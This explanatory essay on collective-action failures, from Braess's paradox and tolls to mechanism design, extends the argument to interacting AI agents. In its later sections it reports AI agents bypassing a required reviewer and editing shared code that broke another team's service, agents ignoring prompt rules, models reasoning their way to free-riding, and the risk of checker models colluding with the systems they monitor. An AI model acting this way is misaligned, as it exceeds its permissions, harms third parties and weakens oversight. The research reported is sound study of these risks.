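Hardin and Olson both describe people who shift burdens onto others or leave shared work to them. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger case, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey take longer.

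In *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, Tittel works through an example with 4,000 drivers who all travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route combines a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as the number of drivers on it divided by 100, with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, a total of 65.

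Now engineers connect the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to drive. A driver can start on the northern narrow road, take the link, and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this takes about 40 minutes. Others follow with good reason, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide road takes 45. Soon everybody uses both narrow roads and the trip takes 80 minutes.

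| What the other drivers do | Trip by an old route | Trip by the new link |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between the old routes | 65 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| All use the new link | 85 minutes | 80 minutes |

The link is quicker for each driver, whatever the others do, yet each of the 4,000 would save 15 minutes if they all ignored it. This meets Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. The new link created the dilemma, since the old network had a good equilibrium.

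A controller who could direct every driver could shorten the average journey only slightly by sending some of them across the link. The average is lowest, at 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use it. Those 500 would take 45 minutes, and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, slightly longer than before the link opened.

The paradox also occurs only within a certain range of traffic. In Tittel's network, the link helps when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and has no effect above 9,000, because the narrow roads are then so crowded that no one gains by crossing over. For Braess's original example, *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) gives the range as 2.58 to 8.89 units of traffic. At 6 units, the new road raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92.

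Nagurney and Nagurney collect reports of traffic improving on real roads after a closure: a new street in Stuttgart that the authorities shut again, a tunnel in Seoul, and 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day in 1990. They acknowledge that it is hard to control demand or measure travel times on real roads, and several of the cases come from newspapers. Some drivers may have stayed at home, and Earth Day that year fell on a Sunday. It can be proved mathematically that the paradox can occur, but the closures are only weak evidence of how often it does. A theoretical analysis from 1983, which they also cite, concluded that under reasonable assumptions the paradox is about as likely to occur as not.

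### How much selfish routing can cost

The price of anarchy measures the size of such losses. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any arrangement could achieve, so a value of 1 means that self-interested choice causes the group no loss.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and needs only two roads. In Tittel's version, 1,000 drivers can take a bypass that always lasts 60 minutes or a short bottleneck that takes no time when empty and 60 minutes when all 1,000 use it. The bottleneck is never slower than the bypass, so everyone takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. If a share *x* of the drivers used the bottleneck instead, the average trip in minutes would be

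$$60\,[\,x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1\,] = 60\,(1 - x + x^2).$$

This is lowest when *x* is one half, where it equals 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off with this split than before, since half the drivers still take 60 minutes and the other half take 30. But drivers on the bypass would switch to the bottleneck unless something, such as a toll, deterred them.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio never exceeds the 4/3 of Pigou's two-road example, whatever the network's size or shape. The proof assumes that delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. The ratio in the Braess example is about 1.24.

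The bound has a short proof. Let *f*<sub>e</sub> be the traffic on road *e* in equilibrium and *g*<sub>e</sub> the traffic in the best arrangement, and let the road take *a*<sub>e</sub>*f*<sub>e</sub> + *b*<sub>e</sub> minutes. In equilibrium every driver has already chosen the quickest route at current travel times. If those times stayed fixed, no rearrangement could reduce the total, so

$$\sum_e f_e\,(a_e f_e + b_e) \;\le\; \sum_e g_e\,(a_e f_e + b_e).$$

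The right-hand side equals the total time in the best arrangement plus a correction for using the wrong travel times:

$$\sum_e g_e\,(a_e g_e + b_e) \;+\; \sum_e a_e\, g_e\,(f_e - g_e).$$

The product *g*<sub>e</sub>(*f*<sub>e</sub> − *g*<sub>e</sub>) is largest when *g*<sub>e</sub> is half of *f*<sub>e</sub>, so it never exceeds a quarter of *f*<sub>e</sub> squared. The correction is therefore at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. The best total is then at least three quarters of the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best total.

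This gives some support to defenders of spontaneous order. On roads like these, total travel time is at most a third higher when drivers choose their own routes than under perfect control, which no real traffic office can achieve. An office that misjudged where people wanted to go could easily add more delay than that. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, even when delays are not linear, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than the best controller would need to route twice as much traffic through the same network.

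The 4/3 bound fails, however, when congestion builds up suddenly. Suppose Pigou's bottleneck takes 60*x*<sup>20</sup> minutes, so that traffic flows freely until the road is nearly full and then slows sharply. Everyone still takes it and spends 60 minutes. Diverting a tenth of the drivers to the bypass would cut the average to under 13 minutes, a ratio of nearly 5, and steeper curves raise the ratio without limit. An overloaded online service can behave more like this road than like Pigou's original.

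The bound also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that when each agent is a sizeable unit that has to take a single route, the worst case for linear delays rises to 5/2. No similar bound applies to the pasture, where ten herdsmen lost two thirds of the value. "Real but bounded" fairly describes ordinary road traffic, but for any other system somebody has to work out how fast the damage grows.

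### Schelling's neighbours

Thomas Schelling studied a different kind of gap between what individuals want and what the group gets. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed two kinds of agents on a line or a board and had them follow a simple procedure.

1. Each agent counts what share of its nearest neighbours are of its own kind.
2. An agent whose share is below a threshold, such as one half, is discontented.
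3. A discontented agent moves to the nearest place where it would reach the threshold.
4. The moves continue until nobody is discontented.

A perfectly mixed pattern can satisfy everyone. Twelve agents stand in a circle, alternating between A and B, and each looks at the two nearest agents on each side. Two of these four neighbours are of its own kind, so with a threshold of one half all twelve stay where they are. If two adjacent agents then trade places, four of the twelve become discontented, and the circle can develop as follows.

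| Event | The circle (the last letter is next to the first) |
|---|---|
| Perfect mixture | A B A B A B A B A B A B |
| Two neighbours trade places | A B A A B B A B A B A B |
| A discontented B moves | A A A B B B A B A B A B |
| Another B moves | A A A B B B A B A B B A |
| A discontented A moves | A A A A B B B B A B B A |
| Another A moves | A A A A B B B B B B A A |

The As and Bs now occupy separate halves of the circle. On average, three quarters of an agent's neighbours are of its own kind, although no agent required more than half. Four agents have no neighbours of the other kind. Each move leaves the mover's own kind more isolated in the old neighbourhood and gives the other kind more unlike neighbours in the new one, which gives another agent a reason to move.

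Separation need not be complete, since clusters of three would satisfy everyone too. The final pattern is also not obviously harmful. Agents that care only about reaching one half are as content at the end as they were at the beginning. The outcome is bad if they would have liked a mixed neighbourhood, or if separation has other effects, for instance on schools. Schelling's result is therefore a reason not to infer people's wishes from the pattern they produce. It doesn't show that mild preferences caused the segregation of any actual city, where discriminatory laws, lending practices and differences in income may have caused much of it.

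### Markets where people know too little

The herdsmen and drivers have all the information they need, but Hayek's argument began from people who don't, and the first welfare theorem does not cover them. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz found that competitive markets are generally inefficient when traders lack some of the facts or some markets do not exist. Some set of taxes and subsidies could make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, even if the government knows no more about individuals than the market does.

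A fire insurer, for example, cannot see who smokes in bed, so it charges premiums that reflect the average number of fires. A smoker ignores the tiny effect of his own cigarettes on everyone's premium. Suppose, for simplicity, that all homeowners are alike and that the revenue from a small cigarette tax is returned to them in equal shares. They smoke slightly less. They lose almost nothing, because the cigarettes they give up were worth barely more to them than the price, but there are fewer fires and premiums fall. Halving the tax would halve the benefit and quarter the loss, so the benefit of a sufficiently small tax always exceeds the loss.

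Greenwald and Stiglitz already assumed that a government lacks the same information, so raising this point, as critics usually do, doesn't refute their theorem. The tax office in the example doesn't know who smokes in bed, but it does need to know how many fires cigarettes cause and how smokers respond to prices. Those are statistical facts, the kind of knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts.

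This reply works much better against someone who wants to apply the theorem across a whole economy. A tax on one good shifts demand for others, each of which may have hidden costs, and the theorem proves only that some helpful combination of taxes exists. It gives officials no method for finding that combination and no motive to choose it over one that pleases a lobby. Greenwald and Stiglitz removed the presumption that an unregulated market is efficient, but whether a particular government could improve on it depends on that government.

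### From herdsmen to AI agents

Hammond and colleagues extend the critics' argument to software. Developers work hard on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its user or developer intends. Even if they succeeded completely, the agents' goals would differ as much as those of the people they serve, and a perfectly loyal assistant would still add the twelfth animal to its user's herd.

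Software may also remove some of the effort that keeps these dilemmas mild among humans. Few people would phone every restaurant in town to reserve a table and then cancel all but one. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could do this in minutes. They also worry that assistants constantly looking for better deals could start a bank run if enough of them moved their users' savings at the same moment.

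Their division of failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion is most useful for predicting what will happen as agents become more capable. Miscoordination occurs among agents with the same goal. People rarely have exactly the same goal, since even teammates may disagree about who should score, but a company can easily give a thousand programs an identical one. Miscoordination should become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' goals are at odds with what other people want. For example, a more capable herdsman finds room for his extra animal sooner, and a more capable seller may discover that high prices are profitable.

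Collusion also matters outside markets. Some AI safety methods use one system to check another's work, and they depend on the two not colluding. The failure of collective action that Olson described would be welcome there, as it is among competing firms.

It is much less clear how likely any of this is. Hammond and colleagues set out to catalogue risks and say they almost entirely neglect the benefits, although they mention that AI systems could help settle disputes, for example as mediators. One of their examples of risk is a 2024 war game in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. That is worrying in a military adviser, but those models are now old, and the game had no real consequences for them.

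Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) similarly argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can behave badly even when each of its components behaves well, so an evaluator has to judge effects across the whole system and against its purpose. They use constructed scenarios, including one in which AI agents trade electricity on a power grid and make the market volatile by herding. The scenarios show how such a failure could unfold but provide no estimate of how often it would.

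Software agents might also escape some dilemmas that trap people. Hardin's herdsman takes the other herds as given when he decides about his own. But, as Hammond and colleagues note, an agent that knows the others are copies of itself could reason that they will probably choose as it does, so it should cooperate. In the public goods game, this reasoning leads a group of perfect copies to contribute in full. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the others to choose the same way. It also helps only where everyone should do the same thing. On the two identical roads that Ezaki and colleagues studied, copies reasoning this way all end up on the same road, unless each tosses a coin.

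## The case that harmful orders keep themselves going

Hardin's herdsmen add animals because they profit from it, so a high enough charge for grazing would stop them. Some sociologists think other harmful patterns last because they shape what people believe and want, which leads people to keep producing them. A charge or a property right may then do little, because people do not see the harm as something they cause.

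### Consequences nobody intended

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) why deliberate acts so often have unexpected results. According to Mica's *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015), sociologists almost unanimously credit this article with starting their debate on the subject. Merton's explanations included ignorance and error, such as relying on a habit that worked in different circumstances. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they ignore any other effects, or feel that their values oblige them to act regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it predicts.

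None of this explains why an unintended consequence would last. Many sociologists of the mid-twentieth century explained persistence by function, comparing society to a living body in which each custom helps keep the whole alive, as the heart does. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) describes three assumptions behind this view that Merton rejected: that the parts of a society fit closely together, that every part meets some need, and that nothing else could take its place. Without these assumptions, a lasting custom can have dysfunctions, which are consequences that make a group or society work less well, and it can serve one group while damaging another.

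Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gives an example of a damaging pattern that lasts. Many white trade unionists in the United States kept black workers out of their unions because they expected black workers to break strikes. Black workers, who had few other jobs open to them, then often did take strikers' places. The unionists saw this as proof that they had been right.

### Castelfranchi's loop

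Castelfranchi built a general theory out of cases like this. Taking up Smith's invisible hand, Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, asked how someone can pursue an end that is nowhere in his mind. The answer is a loop:

1. People act on a belief, for a purpose of their own. The unionists exclude black workers to protect their strikes.
2. The act has an effect that they do not intend. Excluded workers take strikers' jobs.
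3. The effect strengthens the belief or goal that led to the act. The unionists become surer that black workers break strikes.
4. People therefore repeat the act, and the effect follows again.

At first the effect is just one of the act's many accidental effects. Castelfranchi calls it a social function once it helps to bring about the act that causes it. Functions maintain themselves through people's beliefs and goals, although nobody has to believe in them or aim at them. They need not be good for anyone either, since he writes that even deliberate actions may serve collective ends that are "good or bad". He also holds that an order requires this kind of feedback loop and not just a stable equilibrium, which is a stricter test than the broad sense of "order" he used in 2000.

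Invented figures show how the loop can sustain either of two opposite beliefs. Suppose unionists would admit black workers if they expected fewer than 20% of them to break a strike. If excluded from the union, 40% of black workers would break a strike, but only 5% would if admitted. Unionists who expect 40% exclude black workers, and 40% then break strikes, which confirms the belief. If the same unionists had expected 5%, they would have admitted black workers, and the 5% who broke strikes would have confirmed that belief too.

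Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. People's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. The herdsmen cannot gain by changing course alone, whereas a union in this position could gain by admitting the workers, because its strikes would be more likely to hold. But it doesn't find this out, because it would see the evidence only after admitting them.

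Merton reported that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had let black workers in. This is what we would expect from the loop, but the comparison is rough because those industries may have differed in other ways, such as how badly they needed workers. Some unionists may also have excluded black workers out of plain prejudice, or to keep wages up by limiting the number of workers. Either motive would have sustained the exclusion without any evidence about strikes, so the loop may have been only part of the explanation.

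### Elster's objection

Employers gained from all this, because a divided workforce is easier to defeat, but their gain does not explain why a union member votes to keep somebody out. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to arguments that a practice lasts because it benefits someone, which he found all over Marxist and sociological writing. Biologists can explain white fur in the Arctic by its benefit, because animals that are hard to see survive and pass the trait on, but Elster saw no equivalent of natural selection in society.

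Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa set out Elster's five conditions for a valid explanation. The practice must produce the effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the group must not recognise where the benefit comes from. Finally, the effect must maintain the practice through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster complained that writers usually assume this loop instead of demonstrating it.

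Castelfranchi's theory can answer him because it includes the missing mechanism, which is learning. Last year's strikebreaking affects this year's vote by changing what voters believe, so nothing has to cause its own past. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa likewise accept reinforcement as a legitimate kind of selection, in which people keep up a behaviour because of what it brings them. They distinguish this from accident and from inertia, since a practice can outlive whatever once sustained it. That suggests a test for a loop. The practice should fade if its effect stops or people stop learning of the effect, and if it continues anyway, it is only repetition.

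However, this answer does not show that the employers' profits helped sustain the exclusion. Strikebreaking strengthened the unionists' belief, but the profits did not strengthen it and were only a side effect. If they also sustained the exclusion, it must have been through another mechanism, such as employers recruiting black strikebreakers on purpose to keep the quarrel alive. Castelfranchi makes a broader claim of the same sort against Hayek, that spontaneous orders "systematically favor powerful agents" and are not the best outcome available. This is plausible, since powerful people have more influence over what others believe, but he argues for it in general terms and offers no measurements.

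A harmful loop can continue even when people understand it, provided that each person still has a reason to play their part. Castelfranchi suggests that we could not play the role of consumer well if we understood how marketing creates our needs, but plenty of people do understand it and go on shopping. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa consider it an enormous mistake to require that nobody intends or recognises the effect, because hardly any real case meets that requirement and claims about hidden benefits are very hard to refute. The theory seems stronger without it.

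### Perverse orders and mobs

Scholars within the spontaneous-order tradition made some of the same criticism. Storr and Martin (2008), in *On Perverse Emergent Orders*, pointed out that negative belief systems and mobs are as unplanned as language and the common law, yet nobody would call them socially beneficial. They wanted to show that spontaneity alone does not guarantee a good result, and that invisible-hand explanations work just as well for patterns that theorists of spontaneous order seldom discuss.

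This adds to the doubts about Hayek's appeal to evolution, since a harmful belief can arise and last in the same way as a useful custom. It doesn't damage his argument about tin, because no prices or property rights coordinate a mob or a prejudice.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a mob can form. He imagined a crowd of a hundred people in which one will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first breaks a window, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so the size of a riot is weak evidence of what its members wanted. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,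 OpenAI agents involved in a security incident in 2026 cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

A mob also reinforces itself, because everyone who joins makes joining look safer or more normal to the next. But it usually breaks up within hours, when people get tired or the police arrive. A negative belief system can last for generations if, like the unionists' belief, it keeps producing new evidence for itself.

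### Agents that agree on a letter

Experiments with software agents let researchers check each step of the loop. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five encounters, but nobody told them they belonged to a group.

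The groups nonetheless settled on a single letter. This took no more than 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory showed no real preference, picking M 50.8% of the time. Agents kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. By the third encounter, however, they were choosing M 56.3% of the time, mostly because of agents that had failed with both letters. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Matches on M therefore became slightly more frequent, which led more agents to choose M.

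Ashery and colleagues describe this as a bias that can emerge in a group of agents that are unbiased when tested alone. This is true of an agent's first choice, but the tendency to return to M is already present in the individual model and appears when a single agent is given the right history. A safety test that looks only at agents with no history would miss this tendency, though testing them with different memories as well might reveal it.

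All the steps of Castelfranchi's loop are present here. Each agent picks a letter to match one partner, and these choices unintentionally produce a convention across the whole group. The convention makes the same letter succeed again, and the agents' memories of those successes give them reason to repeat it. When Ashery and colleagues added enough committed agents that always played the other letter, the whole group switched, so the agents were responding to what they observed and not just repeating themselves.

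The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and the letter. With one model, committed agents could overturn the weaker letter when they made up 2% of the group, while groups using another model kept the stronger letter until committed agents made up 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that began in agreement on the weaker letter drifted away from it even without committed agents, so success keeps a convention going only if the agents rarely try anything else.

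The experiment did not test a harmful convention, because a group that settles on M is no worse off than one that settles on Q. The models are also old. Still, one letter was much harder to dislodge even though neither was better, which suggests that a convention's persistence need not depend on its merits.

### Helpful agents and the teams they never meet

Harm does occur in an experiment from October 2026. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. One agent, the requester, needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, the owner. The rules required agents to send such requests to a reviewer. The reviewer stopped responding after two warm-up tasks, with ten tasks left. The owner could still edit its own file, so it could make the change for the requester without review, though neither its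 instructions nor its score encouraged this.

In half of these ten tasks, the obvious change would break a service run by another team, which was not there to object. For example, a requester needs to handle 1,000 items per page, and the owner raises the limit of 100 for every service. A separate setting for the requester would have done no harm, and there was a similar safe alternative every time.

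Across all conditions, the owners helped in 46.9% of tasks. They volunteered just over half of these favours, meaning that the requester had written only to the reviewer. The models differed a good deal, as the results after harmless warm-up tasks show.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm, where harm was possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% |
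| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% |

This looks like a harmful order that builds up over time. In 20 runs with GPT-6 Luna, the owner did a favour in 65% of runs on the first task without a reviewer, and in 85–95% from the fourth onwards. The owner was not exchanging favours, because the roles stayed fixed throughout each run and so it never needed one in return. It also saw only its own test results, which did not improve when it helped.

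Comparing agents with and without memory is a better test of the loop, because an agent without memory cannot learn from the effects of its actions. Choudhury and colleagues made this comparison in a second set of tasks, based on real software projects. Gemini's rate of favours was 87.5% with memory and 71% without. DeepSeek's rate hardly changed (46.5% against 45%), and GPT's was slightly lower with memory (56% against 61%). Past favours may have encouraged Gemini, but the other two seem simply to be helpful in the same way each time the same situation comes up.

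The harm does not help keep the favours going. In a set of runs where every task was a trap, 43.9% of favours broke something. When the agents received reports on which earlier edits had caused the damage, this fell to 20.7%, even though they did favours on more tasks (87%, up from 77.5%), because they chose safer ways to help. The unionists saw the effect of their policy and it hardened their belief, but these agents did damage largely because they could not see the effect of their edits, so the problem should be easier to fix.

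### Keeping one another in line

Castelfranchi proposed decentralised social control as a remedy in *Engineering Social Order*. Agents exercise social control when they bring one another into line with a norm, for example by warning an offender, refusing to deal with him, or praising someone who behaves well. It is decentralised when they do this themselves, locally, without waiting for an authority. He observed that computer scientists tend to rely on rigid rules, restrictive infrastructure and security devices. He wanted to keep these but did not think they could produce a good order on their own.

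One reason is that the designers of an open system cannot foresee everything that autonomous agents will do in it. A central authority also sees little of what happens locally. Hayek made this argument about planners, and it applies to policing too. Finally, rules need interpreting and sometimes bending, which is why employees can paralyse a company without going on strike by following every regulation to the letter.

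The favours experiment gives this argument mixed support. Choudhury and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Luna agents to send requests only to the reviewer. The requesters obeyed, but the owners saw the requests in the shared channel and acted on them anyway. Favours fell only from 86% of tasks to 61%, and the share that did harm stayed at about 44%. A rule that told agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but with the reviewer gone, the requesters could no longer finish their work. Keeping the reviewer available worked better than either rule. In a separate comparison, it also ended favours, and requesters completed 93% of their tasks, up from 54%.

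The agents rarely restrained one another. Owners openly refused in only 1.4% of tasks, and when they didn't help, they mostly did nothing. One exception came in runs that deducted points for harmful favours and gave the agents reports of damage. A requester wanted to add a new status to a list of payment stages. The owner noticed that this would renumber the later stages and declined to endorse the change without evidence that nothing would break. Agents may well be able to restrain one another, but they probably need to know about the harm first.

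Social control also enforces whatever norm a group already has. A white unionist who argued for admitting black workers risked the disapproval of his fellow members, which was decentralised social control in Castelfranchi's sense. A person who objects to a harmful norm may lose friends, so each member would rather leave the objecting to somebody else, as with Olson's flood wall.

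## The case for designing the rules in advance

Drivers who fully understand Braess's paradox will still fill the new link, because it remains the quicker route for each of them. People who favour designing rules in advance conclude that if the structure of a situation causes the harm, somebody has to change the structure. Their best evidence is how much results can improve without the participants becoming wiser or kinder. Closing the link saves each of Tittel's drivers 15 minutes, and Gode and Sunder's random traders earned almost all the possible profit once a rule stopped them from trading at a loss.

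Improving individuals one at a time achieves much less than designing the rules in advance. A herdsman who decides against putting another animal on the shared pasture loses income, and the grass he spares makes it more profitable for the others to add animals.

### Barriers, incentives and motives

A designer can make a harmful action impossible, make it unattractive, or build agents disposed to avoid it. Suppose 64 assistants share an online service that can handle 640 requests a minute. Software that rejects every request after an assistant's tenth in a minute would be a barrier, making overload impossible. This works on every assistant, whatever its goals and however badly it is programmed, but it is crude. If half the assistants are idle, half the capacity goes unused even when the others have urgent requests waiting.

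*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that constraints written into an agent's prompt do not bind it as institutions do. The agents that did each other harmful favours are evidence for this, since they acted on requests that the rules reserved for a reviewer.

An incentive, such as a charge for each request, lets an assistant with an urgent job send more requests and pay for them. But it works only on agents that respond to it, and somebody has to apply it. In one experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), certain proof of an offence made agents' reports count, but the agent most inclined to offend did not change its behaviour. Punishment can also become a public good itself, because it uses the punisher's own resources to benefit everybody. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a 2025 study of public goods games with costly punishment,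 in which reasoning models contributed 27–63% of the time and other models 69–94%. Those models are old, but the reasoning models had explicitly worked out that they should free-ride.

The third tool is to give agents a motive to look after the group. In the public goods game, suppose an agent counts one unit for somebody else as *w* units for itself. It contributes if

$$\frac{k}{n} + w\,(n-1)\,\frac{k}{n} \;\ge\; 1.$$

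With *k* at 2, *w* must be at least a third in a group of four and just under a half in a group of 64. It never has to exceed a half, so an agent that cares half as much about strangers as about its own user would contribute in a group of any size. But each user does better with an assistant that cares only about them, so users have a reason to switch to one unless a rule binds everyone.

Tests so far favour prevention over punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an earlier simulated marketplace of 18 agents, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

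### Laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, the computer scientists Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed that designers set social laws for a whole population of agents, deciding in advance which actions to forbid in which circumstances. A social law is useful if every agent that obeys it can still reach its own goals alongside the others.

Their first application was mobile robots. On a floor of ten by ten squares, a very simple law would define one closed loop through all hundred squares and require every robot to move one square along it at each tick. The robots would never collide, and they would not need to negotiate or even see one another. But a robot would need 99 moves to reach the square just behind it. One-way rows and columns, like city streets, would shorten the trips but require a further rule for the crossings.

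Many laws may be useful, so Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggested choosing among them by minimality and simplicity. A minimal law, which forbids as little as possible, resembles the general rules that Hayek admired. The main difference is that Hayek relied largely on evolution to produce such rules, while here an engineer writes them.

The theory assumed that agents would obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this is reasonable when one designer supplies all the agents, but that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. A rival company's robot could cut across the loop and arrive sooner. In an open system, therefore, either something has to physically stop the robot from breaking the law, or the robot has to do better by obeying it.

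### A toll on Pigou's bottleneck

In Pigou's two-road example, the bypass always takes 60 minutes, and the bottleneck takes 60*x* minutes when a share *x* of the 1,000 drivers use it. Without a toll, all the drivers use the bottleneck, although an even split would cut the average trip from 60 minutes to 45. A toll on the bottleneck can bring about that split by making the bypass worthwhile for some drivers.

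One more driver on the bottleneck slows each of the others there by 0.06 minutes. With 1,000*x* drivers on the road, that adds up to 60*x* minutes of delay for other people, which the driver ignores. The toll charges for exactly this delay. If drivers value their time equally, and we measure the toll in minutes' worth of money, they keep switching until both roads cost the same:

$$\underbrace{60x}_{\text{own time}} + \underbrace{60x}_{\text{toll}} = 60, \qquad \text{so } x = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

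This is the even split that keeps the average trip shortest. The same method works for other roads. If a road takes *t*(*x*) minutes when it carries traffic *x*, the right toll is *x* multiplied by the rate at which *t* rises with traffic. A driver's own time plus the toll then equals the total time that one more driver adds, so each driver compares routes by the same measure a planner would use.

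At an even split, the toll is worth 30 minutes. A driver on the bottleneck spends 30 minutes and pays the equivalent of another 30, while a driver on the bypass still spends 60, so no driver is better off yet. The toll office collects the whole gain, and drivers benefit only if it returns the money or spends it on something they want. If the money is shared equally, each driver gains the equivalent of 15 minutes. This may help explain why drivers often oppose tolls that economists recommend.

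The office doesn't have to get the toll exactly right. A toll worth 15 minutes puts three quarters of the drivers on the bottleneck, and one worth 45 minutes puts a quarter there. The average travel time is 48.75 minutes in both cases, so a toll that is 50% too low or too high still achieves three quarters of the benefit. But a toll worth 60 minutes empties the bottleneck and eliminates the benefit.

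### An auction for computing time

The toll office has to know what drivers' time is worth to convert minutes into money, and this varies. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, gets participants to reveal such values. Each participant states what each possible outcome is worth to it. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

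Suppose a shared server has two free hours tonight. Agent A needs both of them for a job worth 10 to its user. Agents B and C need one hour each, for jobs worth 7 and 5. Serving B and C is worth 12 in total, compared with 10 for serving A, so B and C get the hours.

| Agent | Value of its job | Best total for the others if it were absent | What the others get with it present | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
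| A | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If B were absent, the server would go to A, producing a value of 10. With B there, the others get a value of only 5, all of it C's. B therefore pays the difference of 5 and keeps a gain of 2.

B cannot do better by lying, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Any bid above 5 wins the hour for 5. If B bids below 5, it loses an hour that is worth 7 to it. If the job were worth only 4, bidding 7 would win the hour at a loss of 1. In general, an agent's gain equals the total value of the chosen outcome to everyone, minus the highest total value the others could have had without that agent. The agent can't change the second amount, so it wants the outcome with the highest total value, and the organiser will choose that outcome if the agent tells the truth. This holds whatever the others bid.

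Rules are called strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Such rules may suit software agents particularly well. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that pair participants according to their stated preferences, and found that language-model agents came closer to the designer's intended result when the rules were strategy-proof. It also cautions that some of the rules may have been too complicated for the agents to follow.

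### Bidding rings, hidden values and Hayek again

Two bidders can cheat the auction by lying together, even though neither could gain by lying alone. If B and C both claim that their jobs are worth 10, neither pays anything, because A's loss no longer exceeds what the other one supposedly gains. They would get the hours free even if their jobs were worth 1 each, and the server would turn away a job worth 10. One user could do the same by registering two agents. This is a realistic worry, because on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

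Trade between two parties raises a different problem. Suppose a seller values an hour of computing time at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. To make both tell the truth, the mechanism would charge the buyer 4 and pay the seller 10, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 6. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's value is private and neither can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade while leaving both sides free to refuse and using no outside money. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, and achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

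The theorem limits what design can achieve, but it is not a reason to leave people alone, because it covers every procedure, including ordinary haggling. Even when talking costs nothing, Coase's rancher and farmer may fail to strike a worthwhile deal if neither knows what the cattle or the crops are worth to the other.

Hayek's objection is more basic, since he denied that a designer could ever gather the scattered knowledge needed. Designers reply that they don't need this knowledge beforehand, because a mechanism can get participants to reveal it. The server's owner did not know what any job was worth, yet found the best use of the two hours. The study of such mechanisms grew partly out of the same debate about planning, and Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding it.

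The reply is convincing about values but less convincing about everything else. The designer still decides what to auction and who may bid. If the server's cooling fans keep the neighbours awake, the bids will not reflect that. Asking agents for their values can also become impractical. With twenty different hours for sale, an agent might have to value more than a million combinations. Hayek also thought that people often discover what they know only when they face a particular choice. The designer's advantage is greatest where there are few options and everyone affected can take part.

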